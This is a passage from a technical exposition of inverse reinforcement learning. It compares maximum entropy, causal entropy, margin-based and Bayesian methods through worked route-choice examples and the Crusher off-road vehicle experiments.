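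Ziebart and colleagues, who gave this example, call the effect label bias, a term from work on models that label sequences step by step. Such a model compares a route only with the alternatives at each junction, not with routes that branched off earlier, so probability shifts from routes with many forks to routes with few. The forecast can also depend on the direction of travel. If the two branches reach B by separate roads, a driver going home from B chooses among three roads, and each route gets a third.

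Label bias can also make a worse route more probable than the best one. If the reward of route 1 is 0.2 higher, the action-based model gives route 1 a probability of about 30 per cent and route 3 about 45 per cent, although route 1 is better. MaxEnt gives them 38 and 31 per cent.

The bias distorts the learned reward. If drivers use the three routes equally often, the action-based model can match them only by giving route 3 a reward log 2 (about 0.69) lower than the others, even though the drivers don't prefer the other routes.

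MaxEnt counts every distinct path as a full alternative, however much it overlaps with another, so giving each route in the example a probability of one third is not always sensible. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, many drivers will treat them as one route. A more sensible forecast is then 50% for the third route and 25% each for routes 1 and 2.

The likelihood of the action-based model can also have several peaks, so a search for the single best reward can get stuck on a lower one. Sampling with PolicyWalk is less likely to get stuck, because it sometimes accepts a step to a less probable reward.

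### When outcomes are random

The MaxEnt formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as in the Pittsburgh road map, where a given left turn always leads to the same street. Ziebart and colleagues had to use an approximation in their 2008 paper to cover actions with random outcomes.

They imagined drawing all the random outcomes in advance, so that each draw turns the world into one with no chance in it. Within each draw the MaxEnt formula applies, and the forecast averages over the draws. That average is generally too large to compute. They therefore assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same in every draw, which gives

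P(z) ≈ exp(w·f(z)) / Z × (probability of the random outcomes along z).

The problem appears when a driver chooses between a tunnel with a certain reward of −15 and the bridge that jams on half of all mornings, with a reward of −30 for a jammed crossing and −10 for a clear one. The bridge averages −20, so a sensible driver takes the tunnel. The formula gives the tunnel a weight of exp(−15) and a clear crossing a weight of ½ × exp(−10), which is about 74 times as large. It therefore predicts that the driver takes the bridge with a probability of almost 99 per cent and almost never finds it jammed.

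In effect, the formula treats drivers as if they could choose whether the bridge is clear. The only penalty for choosing a clear bridge is the logarithm of its probability, log ½ or −0.69, which is added to its reward. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) described this as the agent "paying" to ignore the true randomness. The error also affects learning, because fitting the formula to drivers who wisely use the tunnel would require giving even a clear crossing a lower reward than the tunnel.

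Their fix is to maximise causal entropy instead of the entropy of the whole path. Gleave and Toyer show that path entropy is the sum of the uncertainty in the driver's choices and the uncertainty in the outcomes, so maximising it favours gambles simply because their outcomes are uncertain. Causal entropy includes only the uncertainty in the choices, adding up the uncertainty of each action given only what the driver knows at that moment.

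Maximising causal entropy subject to the same feature averages gives a backward recursion over situations s and actions a:

Q(s, a) = reward(s, a) + average of V over the possible next situations,

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions,

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The recursion would be value iteration, the standard method for planning under uncertainty, if V used an ordinary maximum instead of the log-sum. For the bridge, the 2008 formula averages exp(reward) over the outcomes, so the much larger term for a clear crossing dominates the average, whereas the causal recursion averages the values themselves. The bridge then scores −20 and the tunnel −15, and the driver takes the bridge on fewer than 1 per cent of mornings. The gradient is still observed minus expected feature counts, and the recursion reduces to the 2008 formula when outcomes are certain.

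Maximum causal entropy also keeps the worst-case guarantee. Suppose a forecaster knows the probabilities of the random outcomes and the demonstrator's average feature counts, but sees each outcome only as it happens. The maximum causal entropy forecast then has the smallest worst-case log loss of any forecast available to them. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey point out that maximising ordinary entropy and then averaging over future outcomes lacks this guarantee. Ziebart's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, develops the principle for games as well as for individual decisions.

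The 2010 paper also tested the difference in a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each was rewarded or penalized for being with the others. Attempted moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. Each model learned from five runs and predicted the moves in a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted better across six versions of the chase.

### A second derivation, and exact sums

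*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) derives the 2008 formula without approximation. Let q(z) be the probability of the random outcomes along path z, ignoring the driver's choices. Among the distributions p that match the observed feature averages, the 2008 formula gives exactly the one closest to q, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z)).

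This makes the derivation rigorous, but the formula still gives the bridge 99 per cent. The minimisation covers every distribution on paths, including those that no driver could produce because they require the bridge to be nearly always clear. If we allow only distributions that a driver could produce, minimising the same KL divergence is equivalent to maximising causal entropy. The two repairs therefore differ only in this restriction, and the restricted version is safer when chance affects the outcome.

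They also found that the passes in the published 2008 algorithm, and in a 2010 revision, only approximate the expected counts that the formula implies, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Their proof uses a world where every action leads to every state with equal probability. In that world, the old algorithm gives all states equal visits whatever the reward, while the formula gives more visits to states with higher reward. The old algorithm still describes behaviour correctly there, because the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

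Snoswell and colleagues' replacement computes the formula's counts exactly and handles demonstrations of different lengths. They tested it on a small simulated frozen lake, where an agent tries to reach a goal and often slips, and measured how much value a planner loses by using the learned reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations, the average loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, against 634 and 597 for the two older versions. Even a perfect agent reaches the goal in only about 82 per cent of attempts on this lake. When they removed the failed attempts from the demonstrations, the loss fell to zero, which is consistent with the formula treating lucky outcomes as the agent's choices.

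The basic version of the exact algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the longest demonstration's length. Padding the shorter demonstrations with a dummy state makes the time proportional to the length instead, which made learning about ten times faster on the small lake and about a hundred times faster on one with four times as many squares. The padded version learned from 13,551 taxi trips in Porto, on a map of 292,604 road segments, in about eight hours. Turns on that map have deterministic outcomes, so the 2008 formula and the causal one give the same results there.

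## Is the reward a margin method picks arbitrary?

Maximum margin planning (MMP) set the penalty for a left turn at 5/3 minutes for a commuter whose choices fit any penalty between 1 and 3 minutes. Critics of margin methods object that 5/3 comes from a convention rather than from the commuter's driving. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, class margin maximisation as a heuristic, justified mainly when the goal is to imitate the demonstrator.

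When run to convergence, MMP always picks the same weights for given data and settings, because the penalty on the squared length of w makes its objective strictly convex, with exactly one minimum. The choice still depends on convention through the settings, which are the way of measuring the length of w, the task loss and the units of the features.

### One comparison, many exchange rates

Suppose a driver's recorded route takes 2 fewer minutes and climbs 3 fewer units of hill than the only alternative, and the required margin is 1. Let the reward fall by a for each minute and by b for each hill unit. The margin requires 2a + 3b ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies this has a = 2/13 and b = 3/13, so one hill unit counts as much as 1.5 minutes.

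If we record the same hills in tenths of a unit, the difference in hills becomes 30, the condition becomes 2a + 30b ≥ 1, and the shortest weights are 2/904 and 30/904. A tenth of a unit is then worth 15 minutes, so a whole unit is worth 150, even though the driver's behavior hasn't changed. In general, measuring a feature in units k times smaller multiplies the value of the same amount of it, relative to the other features, by k².

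The demonstration never fixed this price. The recorded route is better on both counts, so a driver who cares only about time would take it, and so would a driver who cares only about hills. Changing the measure of length also changes the answer:

| Measure of the size of w | Hills measured in | Minutes per hill unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary length | whole units | 1.5 |
| Ordinary length | tenths | 150 |
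| Largest single weight | whole units | 1 |
| Sum of the weights' sizes | whole units | unlimited (minutes get no weight) |

With only one alternative, the task loss sets the length of w but doesn't affect the trade-off c. With several alternatives, it affects c too. On the commute, doubling the task loss of the river road moves c from 5/3 to 1.4, and doubling that of the city centre moves it to 2. Timing the commute in seconds would leave c at 5/3. This is because the city centre saves time and the river road saves turns, so the margins limit c from both sides, and both weights reach their smallest possible values at the same point. The convention has the most influence on c where the data compare routes in only one direction.

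### Reproducing the driver on a new map

Defenders of MMP can reply that the method only has to reproduce behaviour. On the training map it does, since every row of the table returns the recorded route. More generally, Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of reward data are enough to find an optimal policy as long as the environment stays the same.

But the reward usually has to work elsewhere too. Suppose a new map offers a road over a hill that is 10 minutes quicker than the valley road and climbs one more unit. A planner that counts each unit of climb as 1.5 minutes of travel takes the hill road, and one that counts it as 150 minutes takes the valley road. Both planners reproduce the recorded behaviour perfectly, but at most one of them chooses the road the driver would take.

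Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument about policy forecasts. People's decision rules change when policy changes, so a rule fitted to past behaviour can fail under a new policy. Predicting the new behaviour requires knowing the actual rewards people face, not just some reward that fits their old behaviour.

How badly the reply fails depends on the maps. MMP followed roads in a region it had not trained on because the choice there, between road and trees, was the same as in training. When a new map presents a different choice, a single well-placed demonstration helps a great deal. If someone records the driver going over the hill on the new map, this adds the condition 10a − b ≥ 1 (with hills in whole units). The earlier weights already satisfy it, so the price stays at 1.5. With hills in tenths, the price falls from 150 to 2, so the choice of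 units now makes only a small difference.

### The same convention inside MaxEnt

The objection applies to the probabilistic family as well. Lazzati and Metelli put maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt) among the methods that "arbitrarily select a reward" from those that fit. The hill example bears them out. With two routes, the MaxEnt probability of the recorded one is

1 / (1 + exp(−(2a + 3b))),

which depends on the weights only through the sum 2a + 3b. Give MaxEnt the same squared-length penalty as MMP, and it too looks for the shortest weights that produce a given sum. With λ = 0.1 they are about 0.55 per minute and 0.82 per hill unit, and the recorded route gets a probability of 97 per cent. One hill unit is again worth 1.5 minutes, or 150 if someone measures the hills in tenths. Without the penalty no finite weights are best, but gradient steps that start from zero all point in the direction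 (2, 3), so they lead to the same price.

Maximizing entropy does not resolve this ambiguity. It selects one distribution over paths from all those that match the feature counts, but several rewards can still produce that distribution. Suppose thousands of trips show that the driver takes the recorded route nine times in ten. Then 2a + 3b must equal log 9, or about 2.2. The values a = 1.1 and b = 0 fit this, and so do a = 0 and b = 0.73. Recording more choices between the same two routes cannot show which pair is correct.

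MaxEnt has an advantage when the routes offer varied trade-offs and the driver is noisy. On the commute, the long-run shares of the ring road, the river road and the city centre give two independent equations for the two weights and so determine both. MaxEnt would therefore recover a true c of 2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that optimal behaviour leaves a wider set of rewards open than noisily rational behaviour does, and that the noise models behind Bayesian IRL and maximum causal entropy leave the same set open. As in the earlier Bayesian example, the extra information is only as reliable as the assumed form of the noise.

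Even with the right noise model and unlimited data, the driver's behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward. Cao and colleagues count how much freedom remains. If a network has 1,000 junctions with three roads out of each, and every road has its own reward, there are 3,000 unknowns. Knowing the driver's choice probabilities exactly gives two independent numbers per junction, or 2,000 in all. The remaining 1,000 unknowns are the values of the junctions, meaning the total reward the driver can expect from each one onwards. Any assignment of values fits the behaviour, and each corresponds to exactly one reward. This is the freedom of potential-based shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, if the environment's dynamics meet a certain condition, rewards that depend only on the place are determined up to a constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*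 (2026) extends the general result to continuous situations and actions, where the reward is also undetermined wherever the demonstrator never goes.

A model with a few features has far fewer unknowns than that, so when a learned reward looks well determined, much of the reason is the choice of features.

### Margin methods as Bayesian estimates

Most IRL methods optimise the sum of two terms, one for how well a reward fits the demonstrations and one for a preference among rewards. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, linked the families by treating the first term as the log of a likelihood and the second as the log of a prior. By Bayes' theorem, the sum is then the log of a posterior, up to a constant, so each method returns the most probable reward under some posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

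For MMP without its task loss, the matching likelihood is proportional to exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is the reward of the best path minus the reward of the demonstration. The prior is Gaussian and centred on zero. With one demonstration and a prior variance of σ², minus the log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

β × shortfall + ‖w‖² / (2σ²).

Dividing by β gives the shortfall plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ = 1/(βσ²). This is MMP's objective without the task loss. Ng and Russell's method for recorded paths has the same likelihood but a uniform prior. MaxEnt also has a uniform prior, but its likelihood is its own path probability.

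The squared-length penalty amounts to a belief that each of the driver's weights is probably near zero, with the same spread for every feature in whatever units the engineer used. If the engineer measures hills in tenths of a unit and keeps the penalty unchanged, the assumed spread of the weight on a whole unit becomes ten times as wide.

The equivalence has two gaps. The first is that the theorem omits the task loss. Without it, the zero reward has no shortfall, because every path ties for best. The Gaussian prior also peaks at zero, so the most probable reward is exactly zero. MMP avoids this answer because its task loss penalizes the zero reward.

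The second gap is that exp(−β × shortfall) is not a probability. On the commute, the zero reward gives every route a score of 1, so the four scores add up to 4. To turn the scores into probabilities, we divide each by their sum. The best path's reward then cancels, leaving exp(βw·f(z)) / Σ exp(βw·f(z)), the MaxEnt formula. In this sense, the margin method's likelihood is MaxEnt's without the normaliser.

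Choi and Kim preferred the MAP estimate to the posterior average that Ramachandran and Amir had recommended. Their example has five positions in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other jumps back to the left end. The best plan is always to try to move right, and the demonstrations show this in every position. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior average led to a plan that stays at the left end once there, while the MAP estimate led to the best plan. The average fails because the noise model treats rewards that conflict with the demonstrations as unlikely but possible, and the average includes many of them. The example is tiny and built for the purpose, but it shows that averaging over a posterior can lose behaviour that was clear in the demonstrations.

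*Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2014) puts a prior on the centre and spread of the reward prior, so the data can adjust them and the result depends less on the analyst's first guess.

### Terrain that nobody drove on

A MAP estimate is still a single reward, and it differs most clearly from a full posterior on a feature absent from the training maps. Suppose the training maps contain road and grass, and the new map also contains mud. Every path on the training maps has a mud count of zero, so changing the mud weight affects neither the hinge loss nor the MaxEnt likelihood. Only the penalty acts on the weight, pulling it to the regulariser's centre, which is normally zero.

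If a kilometre of road has a reward of −1 and a kilometre of grass −3, a reward of zero makes mud the best surface on the map, and the planner will favour routes through it. MMP and penalised MaxEnt both produce this result. An engineer can centre the penalty on a more cautious value, but then mud's reward is the engineer's guess.

Bayesian IRL has no information about mud either. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the mud weight is identical to the prior, so a planner that uses only the posterior average will drive into the mud like the others. But the posterior also shows how uncertain each weight is. The demonstrations narrow the range of plausible weights for road and grass and leave the range for mud unchanged, so a program can tell which weights are based on evidence.

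For a terrain absent from training, it is enough to check whether any training path contains it. The posterior is more useful in cases like the hill example, where both features appear in the data but never in a combination that reveals their relative weights. Starting from a Gaussian prior with equal spread, the posterior narrows for the sum 2a + 3b but keeps its full width for changes in a and b that leave this sum unchanged. Counting how often each feature occurs would not reveal this remaining ambiguity.

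### Planning with a wide posterior

Suppose the new map offers a choice between 5 km of road, with a reward of −5, and a short cut through 2 km of mud. The posterior gives a 90 per cent chance that mud has the same reward as road, −1 per kilometre, and a 10 per cent chance that its reward is −10 per kilometre. The short cut's most probable reward is −2 and its average reward is −3.8, both better than the road's −5. But in the worst tenth of cases, the short cut earns −20.

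Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a planner, BROIL, that takes both figures into account. It maximises

κ × average return + (1 − κ) × CVaR,

where κ lies between 0 and 1 and CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst few per cent of rewards in the posterior. (How many per cent is another setting.) With κ = 1 the planner considers only the average and takes the mud. If CVaR covers the worst tenth, the planner switches to the road as soon as CVaR gets more than about 7 per cent of the weight. Brown and colleagues want the user to choose the degree of caution for the job. A self-driving car that meets an unknown object should treat it as a hazard, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has much less to lose.

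One experiment tested this on a small grid with white and red cells and an exit. A single demonstration reached the exit over white cells only, which suggests that red is worse than white but not by how much. The experiment drew 2,000 rewards from the Bayesian IRL posterior and compared the resulting plans. The plan for the average reward went through the red cells. MaxEnt produced a highly random policy that sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. A worst-case method called LPAL always avoided red, but matching the demonstrator's feature counts often made it slow to leave.

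BROIL's plans depended on how its users defined a bad outcome. When it measured return relative to the demonstrator's, a cautious setting avoided red cells entirely, and less cautious settings took the shortcut. When it measured plain return, even the most cautious setting crossed one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a long detour over them is risky. Being cautious about the reward therefore does not necessarily mean doing what the demonstrator did.

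BROIL clearly beat MaxEnt and LPAL on average and worst-case return. But Brown and colleagues scored every plan on the same 2,000 sampled rewards that BROIL had optimised against, so its win was expected. The test shows how much return a planner loses by ignoring the posterior when the posterior is right. If the prior gives mud no chance of being terrible, BROIL is as likely as any other planner to drive into it, and Brown and colleagues say their method does not guarantee safety.

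The planning step is a linear program that a laptop can solve in a few hundred seconds for thousands of states. Most of the computation still goes into getting the posterior. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to continuous problems with unknown dynamics.

### Keeping the whole set of rewards

A posterior requires a prior, which is itself a convention. Some recent work tries to avoid a prior by keeping the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the demonstrations. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures how much the ambiguity can reduce performance in a given application, then chooses the plan that does best under the worst reward in the set.

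The worst case also depends on a scale, as the hill example shows. Rewards can be arbitrarily large, so the set needs a bound, such as a + b = 1 with neither weight negative. On the new map, taking the valley road loses 10 when only time matters, and taking the hill road loses 1 when only hills matter, so the cautious choice is the hill road. If hills are measured in tenths, the second loss also becomes 10 and the two roads tie. In still finer units, the cautious choice would be the valley road. Lazzati and Metelli, in their paper on reward centroids, likewise object to worst-case methods in general because nobody knows what bias the choice of bound introduces.

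They find a similar problem in the uniform prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggested for cases where nothing is known. A uniform prior over rewards still favours some behaviours over others. In the commute example, if a minute has a weight of −1 and every c from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the river road is the best route for any c above 3. The prior therefore gives it a 70 per cent chance of being the driver's best route before anyone has watched a trip.

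Lazzati and Metelli therefore reshape the set of allowed rewards so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share of it, and then plan with the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is optimal, this average assigns 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to every other action in each situation the demonstrator visited. Their simulations on small grids show that planning with it in a new environment amounts to repeating the demonstrator's actions as often as possible.

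That is a reasonable default when there is nothing else to go on, but the equal shares hold in the environment where the demonstrator acted and may not hold in the new one. The simulations also have no true reward to check the resulting plans against, so they illustrate the method's behaviour but don't show that it transfers well.

Kim and colleagues, who build feasible sets of rewards from several imperfect demonstrators, criticise probabilistic estimates by constructing datasets that determine the set of correct rewards almost perfectly. On these datasets, a MaxEnt estimate and a ranking-based estimate both stay wrong by a fixed amount. This proves that such failures can happen, but does not show how often they do. Their own feasible sets still contain the constant reward, so their method also needs an extra rule for choosing a useful reward.

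### Data that would settle it

Better evidence reduces the need for these conventions. As in Cao and colleagues' result on watching people in two environments, two noisy choosers who share a reward but discount the future at different rates can reveal that reward up to a constant. One person's choices reflect both an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads, and comparing them with the choices of someone who weighs the future differently can separate the two. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same idea for experts with the same reward but different dynamics or discount rates.

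Cao and colleagues warn that if the two settings are nearly alike, the equations for the reward are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the reward. A reward learned in one environment also transfers only to others that depend on the part of the reward the first one revealed. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the target of a transfer is undefined until someone fixes a normalisation.

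*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore lets the learner choose the conditions under which the expert demonstrates. A robotics laboratory can easily change the mass or friction of an object, but each new demonstration takes a skilled operator's time, so it helps to pick the few conditions that rule out the most rewards. In the hill example, the informative condition was the map on which saving time meant climbing, and one trip there lowered the learned penalty for a hill from 150 minutes to 2.

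## Do slack variables let margin methods learn from imperfect demonstrations?

Ziebart and colleagues, who introduced MaxEnt, wrote that maximum margin planning (MMP) has "significant drawbacks" when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They said this happens quite often, because the demonstrator makes mistakes or the planner models only part of the situation the demonstrator faced.

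MMP handles imperfect demonstrations by adding slack variables, which let demonstrations violate their margin constraints in exchange for a penalty, so the problem always has a solution. The quality of that solution depends on how often the demonstrator errs.

Suppose the commuter misses the exit one day in ten and takes the ring road on the other nine. With λ = 0.1, MMP returns −1.5 per minute and −2.5 per left turn, exactly the weights it returns for a commuter who never misses the exit. The missed exit has a slack of 16 under these weights, but it is too rare for changing them to improve MMP's objective. Here slack lets MMP tolerate an occasional mistake, as its defenders want.

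If the commuter misses the exit one day in four, MMP returns the zero reward. The average trip then has the same feature counts as an even mixture of the city centre and the river road. Both of those routes have a task loss of 4, measured from any recorded trip. With the task loss added, the mixture therefore scores exactly 4 more than the average recorded trip under any weights, so the average slack is at least 4. The zero reward reaches 4 with no penalty on the length of the weight vector, so it is the minimum for every positive λ. MaxEnt, fitted to the same trips, returned small weights that still made the ring road the best route.

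With λ = 0.1, the weights stay at −1.5 and −2.5 until about one trip in five misses the exit, then shrink steadily to zero as that share rises to one in four.

### Paths that no reward can explain

Ratliff and colleagues, who developed MMP, reported the same weakness in *Learning to Search*. They wrote that slack handles demonstrations that are optimal or only slightly worse, but that many real demonstrations are bad enough to harm the planner's performance on new maps. They call the worst cases unachievable, meaning that no reward the learner can represent would make the planner choose the demonstrated path.

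The simplest unachievable path is an unnecessarily long one across uniform ground. Suppose an operator draws a path of 12 squares across a field of grass where 10 would do. Every square has the same features and so the same reward, which must be negative for the planner, so the shorter path always has the higher total reward. MMP's update raises the reward of squares on the demonstrated path and lowers it on the planned path, so each round raises the reward of grass by 12 steps and lowers it by 10. This net upward push of 2 steps would stop only if grass had a reward of zero, which would make all paths across the field tie, but planners such as A* don't allow zero rewards.

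This affects more than the field, because the same grass appears in other demonstrations. Suppose another operator follows a track for 30 squares to avoid crossing 20 squares of grass, which is good evidence that grass is worse than track. As long as the planner still prefers the grass, that demonstration lowers the reward of grass by 20 steps a round (leaving the task loss aside). One wandering path raises it by only 2 steps, but eleven raise it by 22, which more than cancels the decrease.

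Such paths are common. Ratliff and colleagues say that people often draw paths a few per cent longer than necessary, which makes a high percentage of human examples unachievable to some small degree. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) gives more cases from the Crusher off-road vehicle. An expert may leave an inconsistently wide gap around obstacles, make wider turns than necessary, or go left around a large obstacle when going right would have been slightly shorter.

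The route with the missed exit is unachievable in the same way. It takes more minutes and has more left turns than the ring road, so no reward that penalises both can make it best. When the planner returns the ring road instead, the update raises both weights towards zero.

### Normalising the counts

The first repair removes the effect of path length from the update. Let n(d) and n(p) be the counts of squares of each kind on the demonstrated and planned paths. The ordinary update follows n(d) − n(p). The repaired one follows

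n(d)/‖n(d)‖ − n(p)/‖n(p)‖,

where ‖n‖ is the ordinary length of the vector of counts. On the field of grass, the counts are 12 and 10, each divided by itself, so the update is 1 − 1 = 0 and the reward of grass stays where it is. For the operator who follows the track, the ordinary update is +30 for track and −20 for grass, and the repaired one is +1 and −1. The repaired update still teaches that track is better than grass.

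Ratliff and colleagues prove that the repaired update never points against the original one. Multiplying the two vectors together (their inner product) gives

(‖n(d)‖ + ‖n(p)‖)(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between n(d) and n(p). This is positive unless θ is zero, which means that the two paths cross the same kinds of ground in the same proportions. When the paths cross very different ground the two updates are similar, and they diverge as the ground becomes more alike.

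*High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) introduced the idea. That version divides by the total number of squares instead of the vector's length, and Ratliff and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly. The 2010 paper states the same guarantee for totals, but its proof fails when the paths have very different lengths, and the two updates can then point in opposing directions. This happens only when the planned path is many times longer than the demonstration, or the reverse, which should be rare on real maps.

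With this repair, the loop can stop while the hinge loss is still above its minimum, as it does on the field of grass, so the convergence guarantees for the original update no longer apply.

In an example with three training paths, one took an unnecessarily wide route over grass. The ordinary update lowered the penalty for grass so far that the planner could not reproduce one of the other paths. With the repair, the planner reproduced that path, and the grass penalty was about 12 per cent higher.

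A better test compared simulated demonstrators with human ones. Silver and colleagues first had a planner generate training paths from a known reward, so every path was optimal. The two updates then performed about equally well on held-out paths. When experts drew the training and test paths by hand on overhead images, the normalised update did significantly better. The gap appeared only with human paths, so human error is the likely cause. The normalised update also did better on data from Crusher's onboard sensors, where operators gave demonstrations by driving the vehicle by remote control.

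### Demanding less of the demonstration

Normalising does not help with a path that is achievable but slightly wrong. In tight spaces, people sometimes drive closer to an obstacle than the planner would, because the planner pads obstacles to allow for the vehicle's width. The learner then lowers the obstacle's penalty, which conflicts with the other demonstrations.

The second repair treats the demonstration as approximately right. Draw a corridor around it, made up of all the places within a chosen distance β of the demonstrated path. MMP originally required the demonstration itself to beat every alternative. The corridor version requires only that the best path inside the corridor does so. The slack becomes

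s = max over all z of [w·f(z) + loss(z)] − max over z inside the corridor of w·f(z).

Each round now needs two runs of the planner, one on the whole map with the task loss added and one restricted to the corridor. The second run produces a smoothed copy of the demonstration, and the update uses the features of that copy.

This repair works perfectly on the commute. The driver who misses the exit circles the block and then takes the ring road as usual, so even a corridor of zero width around the missed-exit path contains the whole ring road route. As long as both weights are negative, the planner replaces the missed exit with the ring road, and MMP returns −1.5 and −2.5 however often the driver misses the exit. But if the driver circles the block to pass a bakery, the corridor erases that preference too. And if the driver's mistake is to go through the city centre one day in four, a narrow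 corridor doesn't help, because the better route is far from the recorded one.

Subtracting a second maximum makes the loss non-convex and can create false minima, which the original hinge loss does not have. Suppose a driver used a track, and the corridor is wide enough to include the grass beside it. If the current weights favour grass, the smoothed copy runs over the grass, and the example no longer corrects the mistake. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that a single path can lead the method to a poor reward, but report that with more than a few examples, all the local minima they reached were quite satisfactory.

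Silver and colleagues illustrate the corridor's benefit with two paths that ran slightly too close to trees. Without the corridor, these paths kept the penalty for trees too low for the planner to reproduce another demonstration. Adding the corridor tripled the penalty on average, and the planner then reproduced that demonstration.

They also varied the corridor's width and scored each learned reward on held-out human paths, which they did not smooth. On overhead images, a narrow corridor gave better results than none, but the gain disappeared as the corridor widened and began to smooth away real information. The onboard data showed the same pattern, but the effect was small. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, all widths tested, up to about 180 centimetres, scored between roughly 0.59 and 0.60. Researchers can use held-out paths to choose the width.

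Crusher's overhead maps used both repairs. On paths drawn by a team member not directly involved in building the maps, the learned map had an average loss of 0.551, against 0.675 for a map engineers had tuned by hand. This comparison supports the system as a whole but does not separate the contribution of the repairs from that of learning in general.

### Replacing and discarding demonstrations

Learning from onboard sensors introduced another kind of imperfection. A driver on unfamiliar ground plans with what is visible at the time, and the robot records only where the driver went. If the driver heads straight on, sees a dead end and turns round, the recorded path looks like a pointless detour chosen from the start. The driver made no mistake, but the learner is given a different path from the one the driver first planned.

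Silver and colleagues rejected having an expert clean up the data because it would use up much of the human time that learning saves, and because people are no better at spotting small errors afterwards than at avoiding them. They also didn't want to remove every imperfect demonstration, which would discard a large share of the data, including examples that are still useful for learning.

Instead they used slack to find the worst moments in each drive. They split the drive into time steps, learned a reward from that drive alone, and looked for steps whose slack was a statistical outlier. For this stage they recommend a more flexible reward model than the final one, because if even a very flexible reward can't explain a step, the problem is probably the step, not the model. In a test on one drive, they removed about 10 per cent of the steps. This improved the fit to the remaining steps, as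 expected, and slightly improved performance on held-out drives.

The filter assumes that a driver plans fairly consistently within one drive. It can also remove steps where the driver was right and the robot's sensors missed what the driver was reacting to. Silver and colleagues argue that the learner couldn't have used those steps anyway, and suggest that an engineer check them for abilities the robot lacks. This is sensible, but a person still has to decide whether each outlier came from a driver's error or a missing feature.

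Crusher was also affected by the other cause that Ziebart and colleagues had named, a planner that can't reproduce what the demonstrator did. In each planning cycle, its short-range planner chose from a fairly small set of manoeuvres, none of which matched a human's path. Silver and colleagues first learned a reward using the less constrained long-range planner. They then used that reward to score the available manoeuvres, mainly by the average quality of the ground covered, and replaced the human's path with the best one.

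They compared the resulting rewards with Crusher's hand-tuned one, each over 295 runs between waypoints. With the replacement step, the vehicle drove faster and reversed less than with the hand-tuned reward. Operators made about nine emergency stops for safety, compared with eight for the hand-tuned reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. A reward learned for the long-range planner alone led to about sixteen. About three kilometres of demonstration, which took a few hours of human time, had matched a hand-tuned reward that took hundreds of hours to build. A margin method can therefore learn from imperfect human driving, but most of the techniques that made this possible change the demonstrations or the update before slack has to absorb anything.

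### Size without likelihood

Slack measures the size of an error but not its probability. With weights of −1.5 and −2.5, the missed exit has a slack of 16 whether it happens once a week or once a year. Its frequency affects only how many times the objective counts that 16 and therefore, as the commute example showed, whether those weights remain optimal. MMP has no step that converts a slack of 16 into the probability that the driver will miss the exit tomorrow.

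Slack also depends on the reward weights. Under the zero reward, the missed exit and the ring road both have a slack of 4, so slack no longer distinguishes the driver's mistake from the usual route. A large slack may come from a bad trip, a badly chosen reward or an unrecorded feature.

Silver and colleagues' filter partly makes up for this by comparing each step's slack with the spread of slacks across the drive. This picks out unusual errors, but it happens before the final training, and the margin objective does not set the threshold for filtering them out. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015), one of MMP's inventors, turns to the maximum entropy approach to handle imperfect behaviour and forecast what people are likely to do.

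## Can a margin say how much worse one behaviour is than another?

The weights that maximum margin planning (MMP) returns rank the commuter's routes and also give a numerical gap between any two. For the commuter who misses the exit one day in ten, the missed exit scores 16 below the ring road. In the maximum entropy (MaxEnt) formula, a gap of 16 makes the ring road about nine million times as likely as the missed exit, whereas the true ratio is nine.

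Two small examples show where a margin method's gaps come from. Both assume unlimited trips and, at first, no penalty on the size of the weights.

### Two routes

A driver has two routes to work and takes route 1 a share p of the time, where p is more than one half. The task loss is 1 for the wrong route. Let g be the reward of route 1 minus the reward of route 2. A trip by route 1 has a hinge loss of 1 − g, or zero once g reaches 1, and a trip by route 2 has a hinge loss of 1 + g. For g between 0 and 1, the average loss is

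p(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 + g) = 1 − (2p − 1)g,

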